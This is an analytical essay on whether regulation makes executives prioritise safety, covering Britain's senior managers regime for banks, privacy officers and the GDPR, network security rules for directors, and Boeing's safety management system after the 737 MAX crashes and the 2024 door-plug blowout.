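For its evaluation, the PRA surveyed 140 firms in early 2020 and received 120 replies. Among senior managers, 94% said the regime had brought about positive and meaningful changes in behaviour in the industry, and 96% of the departments that ran the regime inside firms agreed. Fewer senior managers, 83%, said the same of their own working practices and those of their immediate colleagues.

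In *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, Reid objects that the sample covered less than 10% of the 1,500 or so firms that the PRA regulates. This is a minor weakness, since 120 firms can represent the rest well enough if chosen fairly. Who answered the survey matters more. One part went to the senior manager in charge of introducing the regime at each firm, and the other to the department that ran it. These people were assessing their own work. They were also answering to the regulator that supervised them, and the PRA itself advised some caution for that reason.

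Answers to narrower questions are more useful, because respondents had less reason to give them all the same flattering reply. The survey asked how the regime had affected particular areas of the firm:

| Area | Firms that reported a positive effect |
|---|---|
| Handovers between managers | 94% |
| Compliance and ethics training | 85% |
| Clarity of board responsibilities | 79% |
| Culture | 71% |
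| Misconduct reporting | 61% |
| Whistleblowing procedures | 47% |

Firms reported the most improvement in handovers, where a manager's own interest is most obvious. Someone who takes over a department wants a record of what was already wrong with it. A good handover also helps the new manager run the department safely, so this result does not prove that the regime produced only paperwork. But firms reported less improvement in areas where bad news has to reach senior management, such as misconduct reporting and whistleblowing.

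The PRA also cites a yearly staff survey by the Banking Standards Board, an industry body. The share of bank staff who agreed that their senior leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. Staff have less reason to praise senior leaders than the leaders themselves do. However, the survey covered a wider range of employees over time. The published comparison also starts in the year the regime began, so it cannot show whether the improvement was already under way.

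### How often anyone paid a price

The PRA had investigated 26 individuals since January 2016, and 16 of those investigations were still open in late 2020. Most completed cases concerned breaches of the older standards. Money Age's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* reports that by September 2020 the FCA had opened 34 investigations under the regime, closed 11 without action and imposed only one fine. These cases take years, so the early figures understate how much enforcement would eventually follow.

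Firms' own disciplinary action is a quicker guide. They must tell the regulator when they formally warn, suspend or dismiss someone, or cut their pay, for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years the PRA received 16 such reports about senior managers, a number it called modest. Yet 94% of firms said the regime had at least occasionally helped them hold individuals to account. They may have done so informally, through a difficult conversation or a quiet departure, but outsiders cannot check this.

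The evidence of consequences for pay is better. From 2014 to 2018, firms reported nearly 400 serious incidents that led them to cut someone's bonus. But separate rules on bankers' pay were already in force, and the PRA could not conclude that the new regime had made the cuts larger or more frequent.

The PRA says it relies on supervision more than punishment. When its officials write to a bank about a problem, they increasingly ask which senior manager is responsible for fixing it. Its chief executive, Sam Woods, told bankers in 2018 to expect to hear who was "on the hook" and how success or failure would affect that person's pay. About 70% of the PRA's supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. This pressure could change an executive's priorities without appearing in the enforcement figures.

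Even so, pressure from a supervisor probably depends on a believable threat. The PRA found that initial nervousness about the regime had faded as managers became familiar with it. They may have learned that the requirements were manageable. They may also have noticed how few people regulators had fined and concluded, as the parents in Haifa perhaps did, that they had little to fear.

### Caution or self-protection

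Half the firms in the survey thought the regime had made the industry more averse to risk, but some firms said this came partly from uncertainty about what they had to document. The finding therefore doesn't prove that personal accountability changes priorities. An executive who turns down a dangerous deal and one who delays a sensible deal until the paperwork is complete are both more averse to risk, and the survey cannot separate the two cases.

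The reasonable-steps duty encourages record-keeping because a manager may have to defend a decision years later. Few cases have been completed, so nobody knows how much documentation is enough, and the safe choice is to record more. American employers reacted similarly to the vague ban on discrimination in the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

Keeping records can itself require action, however. Someone has to ask about the failed tests before a record can truthfully say that the head of operations did. Managers may then learn of a problem they would rather not know about, and the written answer makes it harder to claim ignorance. The regime ended that excuse for named executives, which was one of Parliament's main aims. Records are a weaker check on a manager who knows about the danger, collects a reassuring report and goes ahead.

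Personal accountability may also affect who takes senior posts. Most firms (83%) said the regime had not made these posts harder to fill. But a few had trouble finding heads of operations because the role carried such broad responsibilities, and some said much the same about chief risk officers. If capable people avoid the posts with the most responsibility for safety, the regime could leave those posts to less capable people.

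The British regime addresses one of the problems that Pernell and her colleagues identified in America. Appointing a chief risk officer may lead other managers to relax, but a British bank's heads of finance and operations remain personally answerable for their own areas whatever the risk officer does. No one has yet shown that this makes them take fewer dangerous risks. Researchers could compare banks, which came under the regime in 2016, with the investment firms and brokers that joined in December 2019. The PRA's evaluation did not cover those later firms. Researchers would need to look at decisions, such as whether firms postponed launches or turned down profitable business.

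In November 2024 Britain's finance minister credited the regime with improving standards but acknowledged its administrative burden. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime* (2025) aimed to reduce that burden without undermining standards, and noted that regulators had already begun to decide on applications more quickly. Shorter forms and faster approvals would save firms money, but executives might still keep most of their records, because they will want proof that they took reasonable steps as long as regulators can fine them for failing to do so.

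## How privacy and security rules changed the influence of specialists inside firms

Most large companies that hold customers' data employ a privacy officer, but the job varies widely. Some privacy officers help decide what data a new product will collect, while others mostly register databases with a government agency. The role of bank risk officers varied in a similar way, but the research on privacy officers also compares countries with different legal requirements. The British government surveyed company directors after two new laws on data and security took effect in May 2018.

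### Influential officers in two very different legal systems

Critics call American privacy law weak, incomplete and confusing. Bamberger and Mulligan, in *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, largely accepted this description but pointed out that nobody since 1994 had studied in depth how companies managed privacy. They interviewed American chief privacy officers whom their peers had identified as industry leaders. Their 2015 book, *Privacy on the Ground*, extended the work to Germany, France, Spain and Britain. They told the legal scholar Daniel Solove that they had also interviewed regulators, as well as engineers and other staff in the same firms.

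After almost 100 interviews, Mulligan and Bamberger were surprised to find that privacy officers had the most power, and the most say in company strategy, in Germany and the United States (*Why Are German and U.S. Practices so Similar*). The content of the two countries' privacy laws was very different. Officers in France and Spain more often handled filings and other compliance procedures.

They attribute this to the American and German systems leaving companies more to work out for themselves. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission could act against "unfair or deceptive" practices, but no detailed code set out what counted as unfair, so companies could not be sure what the agency's next case would be about. State laws also made companies notify customers when personal data leaked, so a mistake could quickly become news. German law was much more extensive, but it too stated broad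 duties and relied on officers inside the company to apply them.

Suppose a company with a map app wants to keep a record of everywhere its users go. Under a registration rule, the privacy officer checks whether the company has registered the database with the regulator and listed the right purpose on the form. A junior employee can do this after the engineers have finished. Under a broad duty to treat users fairly, someone has to judge whether users would object, whether a regulator might agree with them, and whether the app could work with less data. That person needs to understand the product and talk to its manager before launch, so the company has a reason to give the job to someone senior. The vague ban on discrimination in the Civil Rights Act of 1964 also made American employers depend on specialists, in that case in equal opportunity.

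### Doubts about the interviews

The studies drew on almost 100 interviews in five countries, an average of fewer than 20 per country, and some of those were with regulators or other professionals. The choice of interviewees is a bigger problem. Privacy officers who influence strategy are more likely to become known as leaders, so the American study partly selected people for the influence it was meant to explain. It shows what an unusually strong privacy office can do, but not how common such offices were.

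This matters less for comparing countries, if the researchers chose people the same way in each. If even prominent French and Spanish officers spent much of their time on procedures, ordinary ones probably had little influence. But five countries are too few to separate the effect of broad duties from that of an active regulator or public breach notices. Other differences could matter too. German employees, for example, can object to workplace surveillance through elected works councils, which gives managers another reason to consult a privacy officer early.

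The officers were also describing their own importance, although the interviews with engineers and regulators provided some check. Influential officers do not always make firms more cautious, since some American risk officers had encouraged banks to buy derivatives. Waldman (2018), building on this research, argued that privacy must also be a priority for the engineers who design products. A chief privacy officer may persuade the board to adopt a principle that the engineers never apply.

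### What the EU's data protection law added

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, brought the whole European Union closer to the conditions that Bamberger and Mulligan thought had empowered privacy officers. It ended the general duty to notify regulators of data processing, which had produced many of the filings. Companies must instead take security measures appropriate to the risk and be able to show that they comply. They normally have 72 hours to tell the regulator about a leak of personal data, and must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high.

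The law also raised the possible cost of a failure:

maximum fine = the greater of €20 million and 4% of worldwide annual turnover

The percentage determines the maximum once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €400 million. The limits are half as high for some breaches, including breaches of the rules on data protection officers. Unlike the small, fixed charge at the Haifa day-care centres, a GDPR fine can be very large and is hard to predict, so executives cannot easily treat it as a price.

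Public bodies must appoint a data protection officer, as must organisations whose main activities involve monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management. The organisation must involve the officer early in any matter concerning personal data and provide enough resources. It must not tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it.

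The law therefore guarantees one of the six signs of priority, a reporting line to top management, but it does not give the officer authority to stop a project. The officer advises and monitors, and the company remains responsible for complying. An officer may have other duties only if they create no conflict of interest, so it is risky to let the same person help design a product and later judge whether it is lawful. The American officers in Bamberger and Mulligan's study had influence because they took part in business decisions, so keeping officers independent may reduce their influence somewhat.

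If Bamberger and Mulligan are right, privacy officers in France and Spain should have gained influence after the GDPR took effect in 2018. The influence of German privacy officers should have changed less, because German law had long required a similar post. Researchers could test this by repeating Bamberger and Mulligan's interviews, ideally with randomly chosen officers.

### British directors after May 2018

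Before the new law applied, the British culture department, DCMS, predicted that the fines and the duty to report breaches would be "a significant call to action" for companies to take security more seriously. It decided not to impose further general security rules on the wider economy.

The consultancy RSM later tested this prediction for the department in *Impact of the GDPR on Cyber Security Outcomes* (2020). RSM surveyed 1,233 people, including 104 board members, mostly in January and February 2020. About half of the board members said their board had given more priority to various aspects of security governance over the previous three years. Between 38% and 47% reported no change, and very few reported a decrease. The most commonly reported increase, at 63%, was in the priority given to understanding the threat.

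RSM reports that 92% of board members attributed the higher priority to the GDPR "at least to a small extent". Only 37% said the law had a "great" or "very great" influence on the board's awareness of security, and 32% said the same of how often the board received updates. These lower figures better indicate how many boards the law changed substantially, because even a slight influence counts towards the 92%.

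Directors also had other reasons to worry about security. The three years included the WannaCry attack of May 2017, which disrupted hospitals across England. Board members who had come to give security a higher priority told RSM that they wanted to comply with the GDPR and avoid fines, but some also mentioned the growing number of attacks and demands from clients. One, at a large property company, thought the changes would probably have happened without the law, though less urgently. All the respondents were also relying on memory to describe the situation three years earlier, and people who have just spent money on compliance may exaggerate how little they did before.

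Britain's largest listed companies reported a similar change. SCL's *Three quarters of FTSE 350 companies discuss cybersecurity more regularly* (2019) reports that 77% of those in a government survey said their boards had discussed and managed cyber security more since the GDPR. The law firm Pinsent Masons adds that 55% of that group had strengthened their security measures as a result, which is about 42% of all the companies surveyed. Nearly all (95%) had a plan for responding to an attack, but only 57% of those tested it regularly. Just 16% said their board had a comprehensive understanding of how an attack could affect the business. The GDPR seems to have led more companies to discuss security at board level than to strengthen it.

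### More attention to what the law covered

The GDPR protects personal data, but companies also face attacks that stop their factories or delete their accounts, even if no customer's details leak. RSM asked staff about both kinds of security, and the answers suggest that companies concentrated on protecting personal data, where failures could be punished by law.

| Staff survey, early 2020 | Data protection | Other cyber security |
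|---|---|---|
| Policies were a high priority three years earlier | 32% | 25% |
| Policies are a high priority now | 54% | 40% |
| Equivalent of at least one full-time employee | 58% | 36% |
| Specific training for staff | 67% | 34% |

Other security work gained priority along with data protection, so it was not simply displaced. Most GDPR training also covered some general security. But 78% of board members said the security updates they received had become more focused on data protection, and 36% of all respondents said this focus had become excessive, to the detriment of other security. As Ocasio's theory of attention would suggest, minimum requirements may raise the priority of the risks they cover partly by drawing attention away from other risks.

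The law also made staff more cautious, which did not always help. Half of respondents said their colleagues had become excessively careful with data, and 27% thought their organisation was spending far more on security than it needed to. These are opinions, and a manager whose project was delayed might call any level of caution excessive. Still, they suggest that not every firm met the new duty at the lowest cost.

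The law requires an organisation to carry out an impact assessment, a written study of the dangers and how to reduce them, before it handles data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. About half of the organisations in the staff survey had done one, and 56% of those had changed their security as a result. Of those that had not changed it, 91% said their existing measures were sufficient. That may have been true, but a firm that had written the assessment only to meet the requirement would say the same.

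### Security rules for essential services

On 10 May 2018, two weeks before the GDPR applied, Britain brought in the Network and Information Systems Regulations. They covered operators of essential services in energy, transport, water, health and digital infrastructure, as well as online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing companies. These organisations had to take "appropriate and proportionate" security measures and report serious incidents. The rules did not make managers personally liable.

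DCMS's *Post-Implementation Review of the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018* (2020) reports that 60% of 111 operators said the rules had made security a higher priority for senior management. One operator said the rules had "brought cyber security to the fore at board level". Regulators, who had less reason to present the operators favourably, also saw more interest and investment from boards.

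However, 99% of operators had been taking some action before the rules began, and 83% gave compliance with the GDPR as one of their reasons. Because the two laws arrived in the same month, directors and researchers could not easily tell which one had changed directors' priorities. Most regulators thought operators would continue to improve without the rules, but more slowly. If so, the rules mainly affected when operators spent money on security. Earlier spending can still reflect a rise in security's strategic standing, because security work is easy to postpone and one regulator thought some operators would otherwise have deferred it.

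In the UK government's *Second Post Implementation Review of the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018*, completed in 2022, 71% of responding operators reported more support from their board. This does not show that the effect had grown since 2020, because the question was different and only 68 operators replied, about 16% of those covered. Companies that took security seriously may also have been more willing to answer a voluntary survey. The RPC (2022), the committee that scrutinises such reviews, judged the evidence proportionate for recommending improvements to the rules, a lower standard than proof that the rules worked.

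The second review also compared the 79% of operators that had introduced or updated security policies because of the rules with the 33% of all British businesses that had a formal security policy. But 65 of the 68 operators were large organisations, and most British businesses are very small. A fairer comparison would be with large companies that the rules didn't cover.

Regulators assessed operators of essential services in advance but supervised digital companies only after a problem arose. Of the 13 digital companies that answered the question, only 31% reported more board support. This fits Bamberger and Mulligan's emphasis on active enforcement, but the sample is small, and in 2020 many of the digital companies that saw no change explained that security was already a priority.

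Sixty-one operators, 14% of the total, had put improvement plans in place to reduce weaknesses in their systems. These plans are firmer evidence of change because a regulator can check whether an operator has replaced an outdated system, but not whether its directors care more about security. Even so, the government admitted that regulators lacked resources and were not using their enforcement powers when the facts justified it. It could not tell whether the rules had prevented any incidents, and some organisations may have avoided reporting incidents for fear of a fine.

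### Did the priority last?

Britain's yearly Cyber Security Breaches Survey began before the GDPR applied, so it covers the years before and after the 2018 changes. In the edition carried out in late 2018, 30% of businesses and 36% of charities said they had changed their security policies because of the law, according to DataIQ's *GDPR fuels fall in cyber attacks, government claims*. The latest edition, DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), covers 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities surveyed between August and December 2025.

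Security was a high priority for senior management in 72% of businesses, much the same as in the previous two years. Among charities the share fell from 68% to 60%, the lowest since the survey in late 2017. This is consistent with a rise when the GDPR arrived, followed by a gradual loss of interest. But the latest fall came from small charities, and lack of money may explain it better than familiarity with the law.

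The share of businesses with a board member responsible for security is a more concrete measure than stated priority. It fell between the 2020/2021 and 2024/2025 editions, although the GDPR's duties and fines remained in force throughout. The drop suggests that some firms treated the new law as a temporary project. Others may have reasonably moved the work from the board to a competent manager once the main changes were complete.

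Among large businesses, those with at least 250 employees, every respondent said security was a high priority. Their arrangements varied much more:

| Large businesses, late 2025 | Share |
|---|---|
| Security is a high priority for senior management | 100% |
| Senior managers receive updates at least quarterly | 81% |
| Formal plan for responding to incidents | 76% |
| Formal security strategy | 74% |
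| Board member responsible for security | 68% |
| Reviews risks from immediate suppliers | 48% |

The sample of large businesses was small, and their respondents were often security managers describing what senior colleagues thought. Still, when everyone gives the same answer, the question cannot show which firms would delay a product to fix a weakness. The survey had no question about such choices. One employee of a small professional firm doubted that its leaders thought about security at all, saying that "they just want to tell clients we are secure".

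### Directors who must approve security measures and take training

The EU's second network security directive, NIS2, gives directors duties of their own. Member states had until 17 October 2024 to write it into national law. In the organisations it covers, the management body, usually the board, must approve the security measures and oversee how staff carry them out. National laws must allow authorities to hold members of this body liable if the organisation breaks these rules. The body's members must also take training to learn to identify risks and judge whether the organisation is managing them well. The directive only encourages similar training for other staff.

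These duties respond to a gap in directors' knowledge. Slaughter and May's *Government publishes the 2025 Cyber Security Breaches Survey* notes that in some British organisations, the board members responsible for security did not necessarily understand it. A director who cannot follow a technical report has little choice but to trust whoever wrote it. Training directors may work better than compulsory diversity courses did in American firms, where the courses tried to change managers' attitudes and did not lead to more promotions for women and black employees. A director may only need to learn to ask which systems would fail first and how long repairs would take, which is easier to teach.

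A board could still meet both duties with little effort, by attending a short course and approving a document its security department had already written. The duty to approve would matter more if directors had to choose between options with different costs and risks, because they would then have to decide how much risk to accept. Possible personal liability gives directors a reason to read the document before approving it, but also, as with Britain's senior bankers, a reason to commission reports mainly to protect themselves.

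Most member states missed the deadline. Belgium's law took effect on time, but Germany's only in December 2025. Results from 2025 and 2026 therefore reflect at most the first two years of the new duties, and in some countries only a few months. Researchers could use the delay to compare directors in countries that acted early with directors in countries that acted late.

Britain had left the EU, and its boards had no new legal duty to approve security measures or take training. In April 2025 the government launched a voluntary code on how boards should manage security, which about half of large businesses had heard of by the end of the year. Yet DSIT found that the share of businesses with a board member responsible for security rose from 27% to 31% in 2025, after years of decline. Interviewees linked their boards' greater interest to news of attacks on large companies, including retailers.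 The same news could explain any rise in EU directors' attention in 2025, unless their attention rose more than in Britain, or earlier in Belgium than in Germany.

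## Boeing's required safety management system and its board

Directors in the EU must approve their organisations' security measures, but can do so without changing how the company makes its other decisions. A safety management system is supposed to make safety part of those decisions too. Boeing promised its regulator such a system in 2015. Two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed within the next four years, and a panel blew out of another in January 2024. Government investigators and an expert panel have since examined how far Boeing applied the system in its factory, and a court has considered what its board did about safety.

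### What a safety management system requires

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, describes a safety management system as a formal, top-down way for a whole organisation to manage risk. The system has four parts. Safety policy sets goals and responsibilities. In risk management, staff identify hazards, judge how likely and how serious they are, and choose controls. Assurance means checking whether the controls work. Promotion covers training, communication and encouraging workers to report hazards without fear of punishment.

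Suppose experienced mechanics report that new colleagues do not record the parts they remove. Under the system, a manager logs the report, and analysts estimate how often a part might go missing and what could then happen in flight. The company might simplify the instructions or add an inspection. Some months later, it counts the unrecorded removals and has to try something else if the number has not fallen.

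The FAA's rules also require an accountable executive, who has final authority over operations, controls the money and staff needed for them, and is ultimately responsible for their safety. A company therefore cannot give the role to a safety officer with no budget. The accountable executive must sign the safety policy and regularly review the company's safety performance. However, the rules do not provide for personal fines like those British regulators can impose on senior bankers.

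According to FAA guidance, a safety management system "obligates organizations to manage safety with the same level of priority" as other core business processes. The FAA was therefore openly trying to make safety a higher strategic priority. But Boeing still identifies its own hazards and chooses its own controls, so it could write excellent procedures without applying them to its most important decisions.

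### From a settlement to a rule

When the FAA asked manufacturers in 2009 about requiring safety management systems, Boeing supported the principles but expected little benefit to its own safety and compliance. It wanted companies to adopt them voluntarily, which would make regulation unnecessary.

In December 2015 Boeing settled a series of FAA investigations into alleged lapses in quality and certification. It paid $12 million and promised to carry out a safety management plan it had already written. Safety management is the first of the agreement's twelve subjects (FAA, 2015). Boeing also had to improve management oversight and accountability, and faced up to $24 million in further penalties over five years if it did not comply, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Boeing to pay $12M to settle U.S. jet safety cases* (2015).

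That year the FAA required certain airlines, but not manufacturers, to have safety management systems. Boeing had promised a system under threat of penalties, but regulators and investigators later called it voluntary because no regulation required it.

| Date | Safety management system | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Boeing promises the FAA a system | Boeing pays $12 million |
| October 2018 and March 2019 | Still under development | Two 737 MAX crashes kill 346 people |
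| December 2020 | FAA accepts the system | FAA and Boeing agree on further penalties |
| June 2021 | System begins operating | |
| September 2023 | Not yet fully in use on the 737 production line | Workers close a door plug without its bolts |
| January 2024 | | The door plug blows out in flight |
| April 2024 | FAA publishes a rule for manufacturers | |
| May 2027 | Boeing's deadline to comply with the rule | |

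The FAA imposed the further penalties, which totalled $5.4 million, because Boeing had missed some of its targets and because some managers "did not sufficiently prioritize compliance" with FAA regulations. In the same month, the FAA accepted Boeing's safety procedures. The two decisions are compatible, because a company can have adequate procedures that its managers do not prioritise.

The penalty was less than a quarter of the maximum, which Boeing had known since 2015. Like the fine at the Haifa day-care centres, it was small and predictable enough for a firm to treat as a price. The crashes cost Boeing far more. In January 2021 it agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation, to avoid prosecution for defrauding the FAA during the development of the 737 MAX, PBS reported. That was more than 140 times what it paid under the 2015 agreement.

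After the crashes, Congress ordered the FAA to require manufacturers to have safety management systems. The rule took effect in May 2024 and gave most companies, including Boeing, three years to comply, so in 2026 Boeing's system was still in transition, more than ten years after the company had promised it.

### The gap between senior management and other staff

The same law set up an expert panel, whose report is the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. Under an ODA, the FAA lets selected company employees approve designs and inspect aircraft on its behalf. Boeing had more than 1,000 such employees.

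The panel's 24 members came from NASA, the FAA, unions, airlines, other manufacturers, universities and a law firm. Between March 2023 and February 2024 they held more than 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA staff, analysed seven surveys by Boeing and two unions, and read more than 4,000 pages of company documents. They made 27 findings and 53 recommendations. The FAA accepted every recommendation, including 44 addressed to Boeing alone, in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

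The panel's main finding was a "disconnect" between senior management and other staff on safety culture. Boeing's leaders had published policies and reports that described the company as committed to safety, but many employees could not explain what the safety management system was for or how it worked. Staff in every discipline doubted that the system would last. The panel did not publish how many people at each level gave each answer, so the size of the gap is unknown.

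Part of the explanation may be how employees reported problems. They distrusted the anonymity of Speak Up, Boeing's reporting portal, and preferred to tell their own managers, who did not consistently enter the reports into the safety management system. Some managers who decided on pay and promotions could also be asked to investigate reports from their own teams. Senior executives could therefore study the system's figures in good faith without learning about problems that mechanics had reported to their supervisors.

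The system also showed signs of decoupling. Panel members thought Boeing had written its documents mainly to satisfy international and FAA requirements, and they struggled to find guidance for ordinary employees on what to do. Boeing counted how many people had completed the training but did not measure what they had learned. However, the panel thought the training had improved each year, and it praised a programme in which employees taught the principles to colleagues.

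The most relevant finding for top management was that Boeing had no detailed procedure for identifying which business decisions affected safety, or for assessing them. It had applied its safety management system to some business decisions, but its detailed procedures covered only product safety. Boeing therefore had a clear way to assess a change to a wing component, but might not have had one for a decision to build more aircraft each month.

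Some panel members had interests of their own. One led the union district that went on strike at Boeing in September 2024, and others worked for airlines that bought Boeing's aircraft or for companies that made engines for them. Some of the employees interviewed said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. These influences could have made the findings either harsher or milder. The missing procedure is firmer evidence than the interviews, because Boeing could have disproved that finding by producing the document.

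### Four missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, about six minutes after an Alaska Airlines flight left Portland, Oregon, a door plug covering an unused exit came off the aircraft. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries. The panel's report came out seven weeks later. The panel had not investigated the accident, because that was the job of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency.

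The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug* (2025) concluded that the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug in September 2023 so a contractor could repair rivets. Nobody made the required record, so no inspector checked the plug after it was closed.

Boeing had known for years that workers had trouble with these records. The instructions were more than 50 pages long, and the company had revised them substantially 11 times since 2013. In June 2023 it began a formal risk assessment of parts removal under the safety management system. Workers opened the plug three months later, before the assessment was finished, so it came too late to prevent the accident.

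The NTSB also criticised how Boeing handled changes in its workforce. Monthly 737 production was about 52 before the crashes, fell below ten during the pandemic and recovered to between 30 and 38 before the accident. Boeing hired many people with no manufacturing experience. A vice president estimated that 25% to 30% of employees had more than ten years' experience, compared with nearly 50% a decade earlier. Boeing did not formally assess the safety risks of relying on a less experienced workforce.

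Boeing's management routinely reviewed the company's readiness before changing the production rate. According to the NTSB, this review considered whether Boeing could produce the aircraft, looking at matters such as the supply of parts and available workers. A full safety assessment would also have considered hazards that could lead to an accident, but Boeing's safety management system did not yet fully address whether the factory could safely build faster.

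Boeing's door team had 24 members, but the most experienced believed he was the only one who could work on every type of 737 door. He was on leave on the two days when workers opened and closed the door plug. Managers who only counted available workers could have concluded that the team was adequately staffed, but a safety assessment might have led them to consider what would happen when he was away.

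The NTSB interviewed 15 production and quality staff, front-line managers and contractors at Boeing, and none could explain what a safety management system was. Several mentioned pressure to meet deadlines, but most thought it a normal part of the job. Investigators planned a wider survey but cancelled it after a seven-week strike, and they could not determine whether there had been harmful pressure on the production line. The accident therefore does not prove that executives knowingly put the schedule before safety.

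A separate case offers more direct evidence. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for alleged violations between September 2023 and February 2024. The FAA said a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague, who acted on the FAA's behalf, to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the colleague had found that the aircraft did not comply. If the allegation is right, someone at Boeing was still putting the schedule first more than two years after the safety management system began operating. The allegation does not show that top management knew about the pressure or approved of it.

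### What Delaware law requires of directors

Boeing is incorporated in Delaware, where directors have a legal duty of oversight. They must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that informs them of the company's central risks, and must not ignore the warnings it gives them. Shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf, but they have to show bad faith, not just carelessness. For many years most of these lawsuits failed at an early stage.

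In Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder's lawsuit to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice-cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak in which three people died. The directors pointed out that the company had food-safety manuals, commissioned audits and underwent government inspections. The court replied that following food-safety regulations did not show that the board itself had tried to oversee food safety.

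According to the shareholder's complaint, Blue Bell's board had no food-safety committee and no regular time to discuss the subject. Managers had received worrying inspection results but had no instructions to report safety problems to the board, and its minutes showed no sign that directors heard about the results. The court considered food safety "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so a board that made no effort to monitor it could be acting in bad faith.

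In September 2021 a Delaware judge, Morgan Zurn, applied the same reasoning to Boeing. She allowed shareholders to pursue their claim that, before the crashes, the board had no committee directly responsible for aircraft safety, did not discuss safety regularly and did not require managers to report on it. She found that the occasional reports managers chose to make were not enough. She also allowed a claim that directors had ignored the warning of the first crash and treated it largely as a public-relations problem. She found that the aircraft's compliance with FAA requirements did not defeat the claims.

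The period covered by the lawsuit included the years after the 2015 settlement. If the shareholders were right, Boeing's promise to the FAA of a company-wide safety management system was not enough to make its board set up a regular process for overseeing aircraft safety.

Zurn had to assume that the shareholders' allegations were true, and the case settled before a trial could test them. But the shareholders based many of their claims on board minutes and other internal records, although a board may discuss more than its minutes mention.

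### The settlement and the changes to the board

The directors agreed to a settlement of $237.5 million in November 2021, without admitting wrongdoing. Boeing also agreed to:

- add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety
- keep at least three directors with safety experience
- keep the posts of chief executive and board chair separate
- maintain an independent ombudsperson for at least five years, to whom employees who did certification work for the FAA could take their concerns
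- publish a yearly safety report

The settlement was almost 14 times what Boeing had paid under its 2015 agreement with the FAA. But the directors' insurers paid it, not the directors themselves, and the money went to Boeing because the shareholders had sued on its behalf. The case may still have damaged the directors' reputations.

The board made several changes after the crashes but before the Delaware ruling and the FAA's rule for manufacturers. In 2019 it created a permanent safety committee, gave a new safety organisation a direct reporting line to it, and separated the posts of chair and chief executive. In 2020 it allowed the company to take back bonuses from executives whose violations or negligent supervision compromised safety. The crashes, and the lawsuits and public anger that followed, are a more likely cause of these changes than the promise Boeing had made in 2015.

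Safety still had only a small place in executives' annual bonuses. For 2022, the overall company score was 116% of target, and product safety contributed five of those percentage points:

share from product safety = 5 ÷ 116 ≈ 4%

A safety failure could also have other personal consequences for executives. Boeing replaced its chief executive after the crashes and again after the door-plug accident. The long-term pay plan also required executives to complete safety management training. Even so, the product-safety part of the annual bonus would have given an executive little reason to delay deliveries in 2022.

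The Delaware cases also have a weakness similar to one Edelman described in employment law. Because the test is good faith, a board can reduce its legal risk by forming a committee, scheduling reports and keeping careful minutes, without having to show that its decisions made the aircraft safer. The law therefore gives directors a strong reason to stay informed about safety, but a much weaker reason to accept a delay because of what they learn.

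### How the system could govern the schedule

For the safety management system to influence production schedules, Boeing would first need to specify which business decisions must go through it. The obvious ones are raising production targets, making large changes to the workforce, and moving unfinished aircraft along the line. The accountable executive would also need to receive the safety assessment before each decision, because an executive who has already promised airlines more aircraft has a strong reason to treat any hazard as manageable.

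The company would also need to say in advance what would stop production. If Boeing wanted to build four more 737s a month, it could require every shift to have at least two people who can do each unusual but critical job, and limit how much unfinished work leaves the factory. If a team had too few trained people, Boeing would delay the increase until it had trained more. Without such requirements, managers could list the shortage as a risk, promise more training and raise production on the planned date.

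Boeing introduced a similar process, called "move ready", after the accident. A 737 cannot go to the next position on the production line until workers have completed certain tasks, unless managers carry out a safety assessment and have a plan to reduce the risk. This makes the safety management system part of scheduling. However, a manager under pressure could use the exception routinely, so to judge the process, outsiders would need to know how often aircraft moved with unfinished tasks and how often an assessment kept one in place.

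The FAA also worked with Boeing on six measures of the factory's condition, including employee proficiency and the amount of unfinished work. The NTSB reports that these measures became more focused on risk than on production, and that poor results can trigger action under the safety management system. Executives could get earlier warning of problems, but changing the schedule would still depend on who can act on that warning and whether their superiors support a delay.

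### Was the system too new to judge?

Boeing's system had been operating for little more than two years when workers left out the bolts, and the company did not plan to integrate it fully into production until 2025. The FAA official who advised Boeing thought the company had done well in developing the system. The NTSB called the system "immature" in its full report, which suggests that it might improve with time, but "inadequate" in its press summary, *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*.

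The FAA did not specifically inspect Boeing's voluntary system, and none of the FAA inspectors the NTSB interviewed had been trained to do so. An accident under a young, largely uninspected system is weak evidence about what a binding and well-enforced rule would achieve.

But Boeing partly controlled how long the safety management system took to mature. It had a plan in 2015 but took more than five years to begin operating the system. NTSB member Todd Inman believed Boeing wanted to improve, but described its progress as "an evolution of over ten years". After the pandemic, Boeing roughly tripled 737 production before it had brought the system fully onto the production line. Returning to a familiar production rate is easier than changing how a large company handles risk, and the crashes and the pandemic disrupted both. Still, the fact that Boeing raised production first is some evidence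 of its priorities.

In 2025, the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said that Boeing's new chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, had made many safety improvements but needed to do more (OPB, 2025). The NTSB asked the FAA to appoint an independent panel to review safety culture across Boeing's commercial aircraft business. That review could show whether the gap between senior management and other staff had narrowed.

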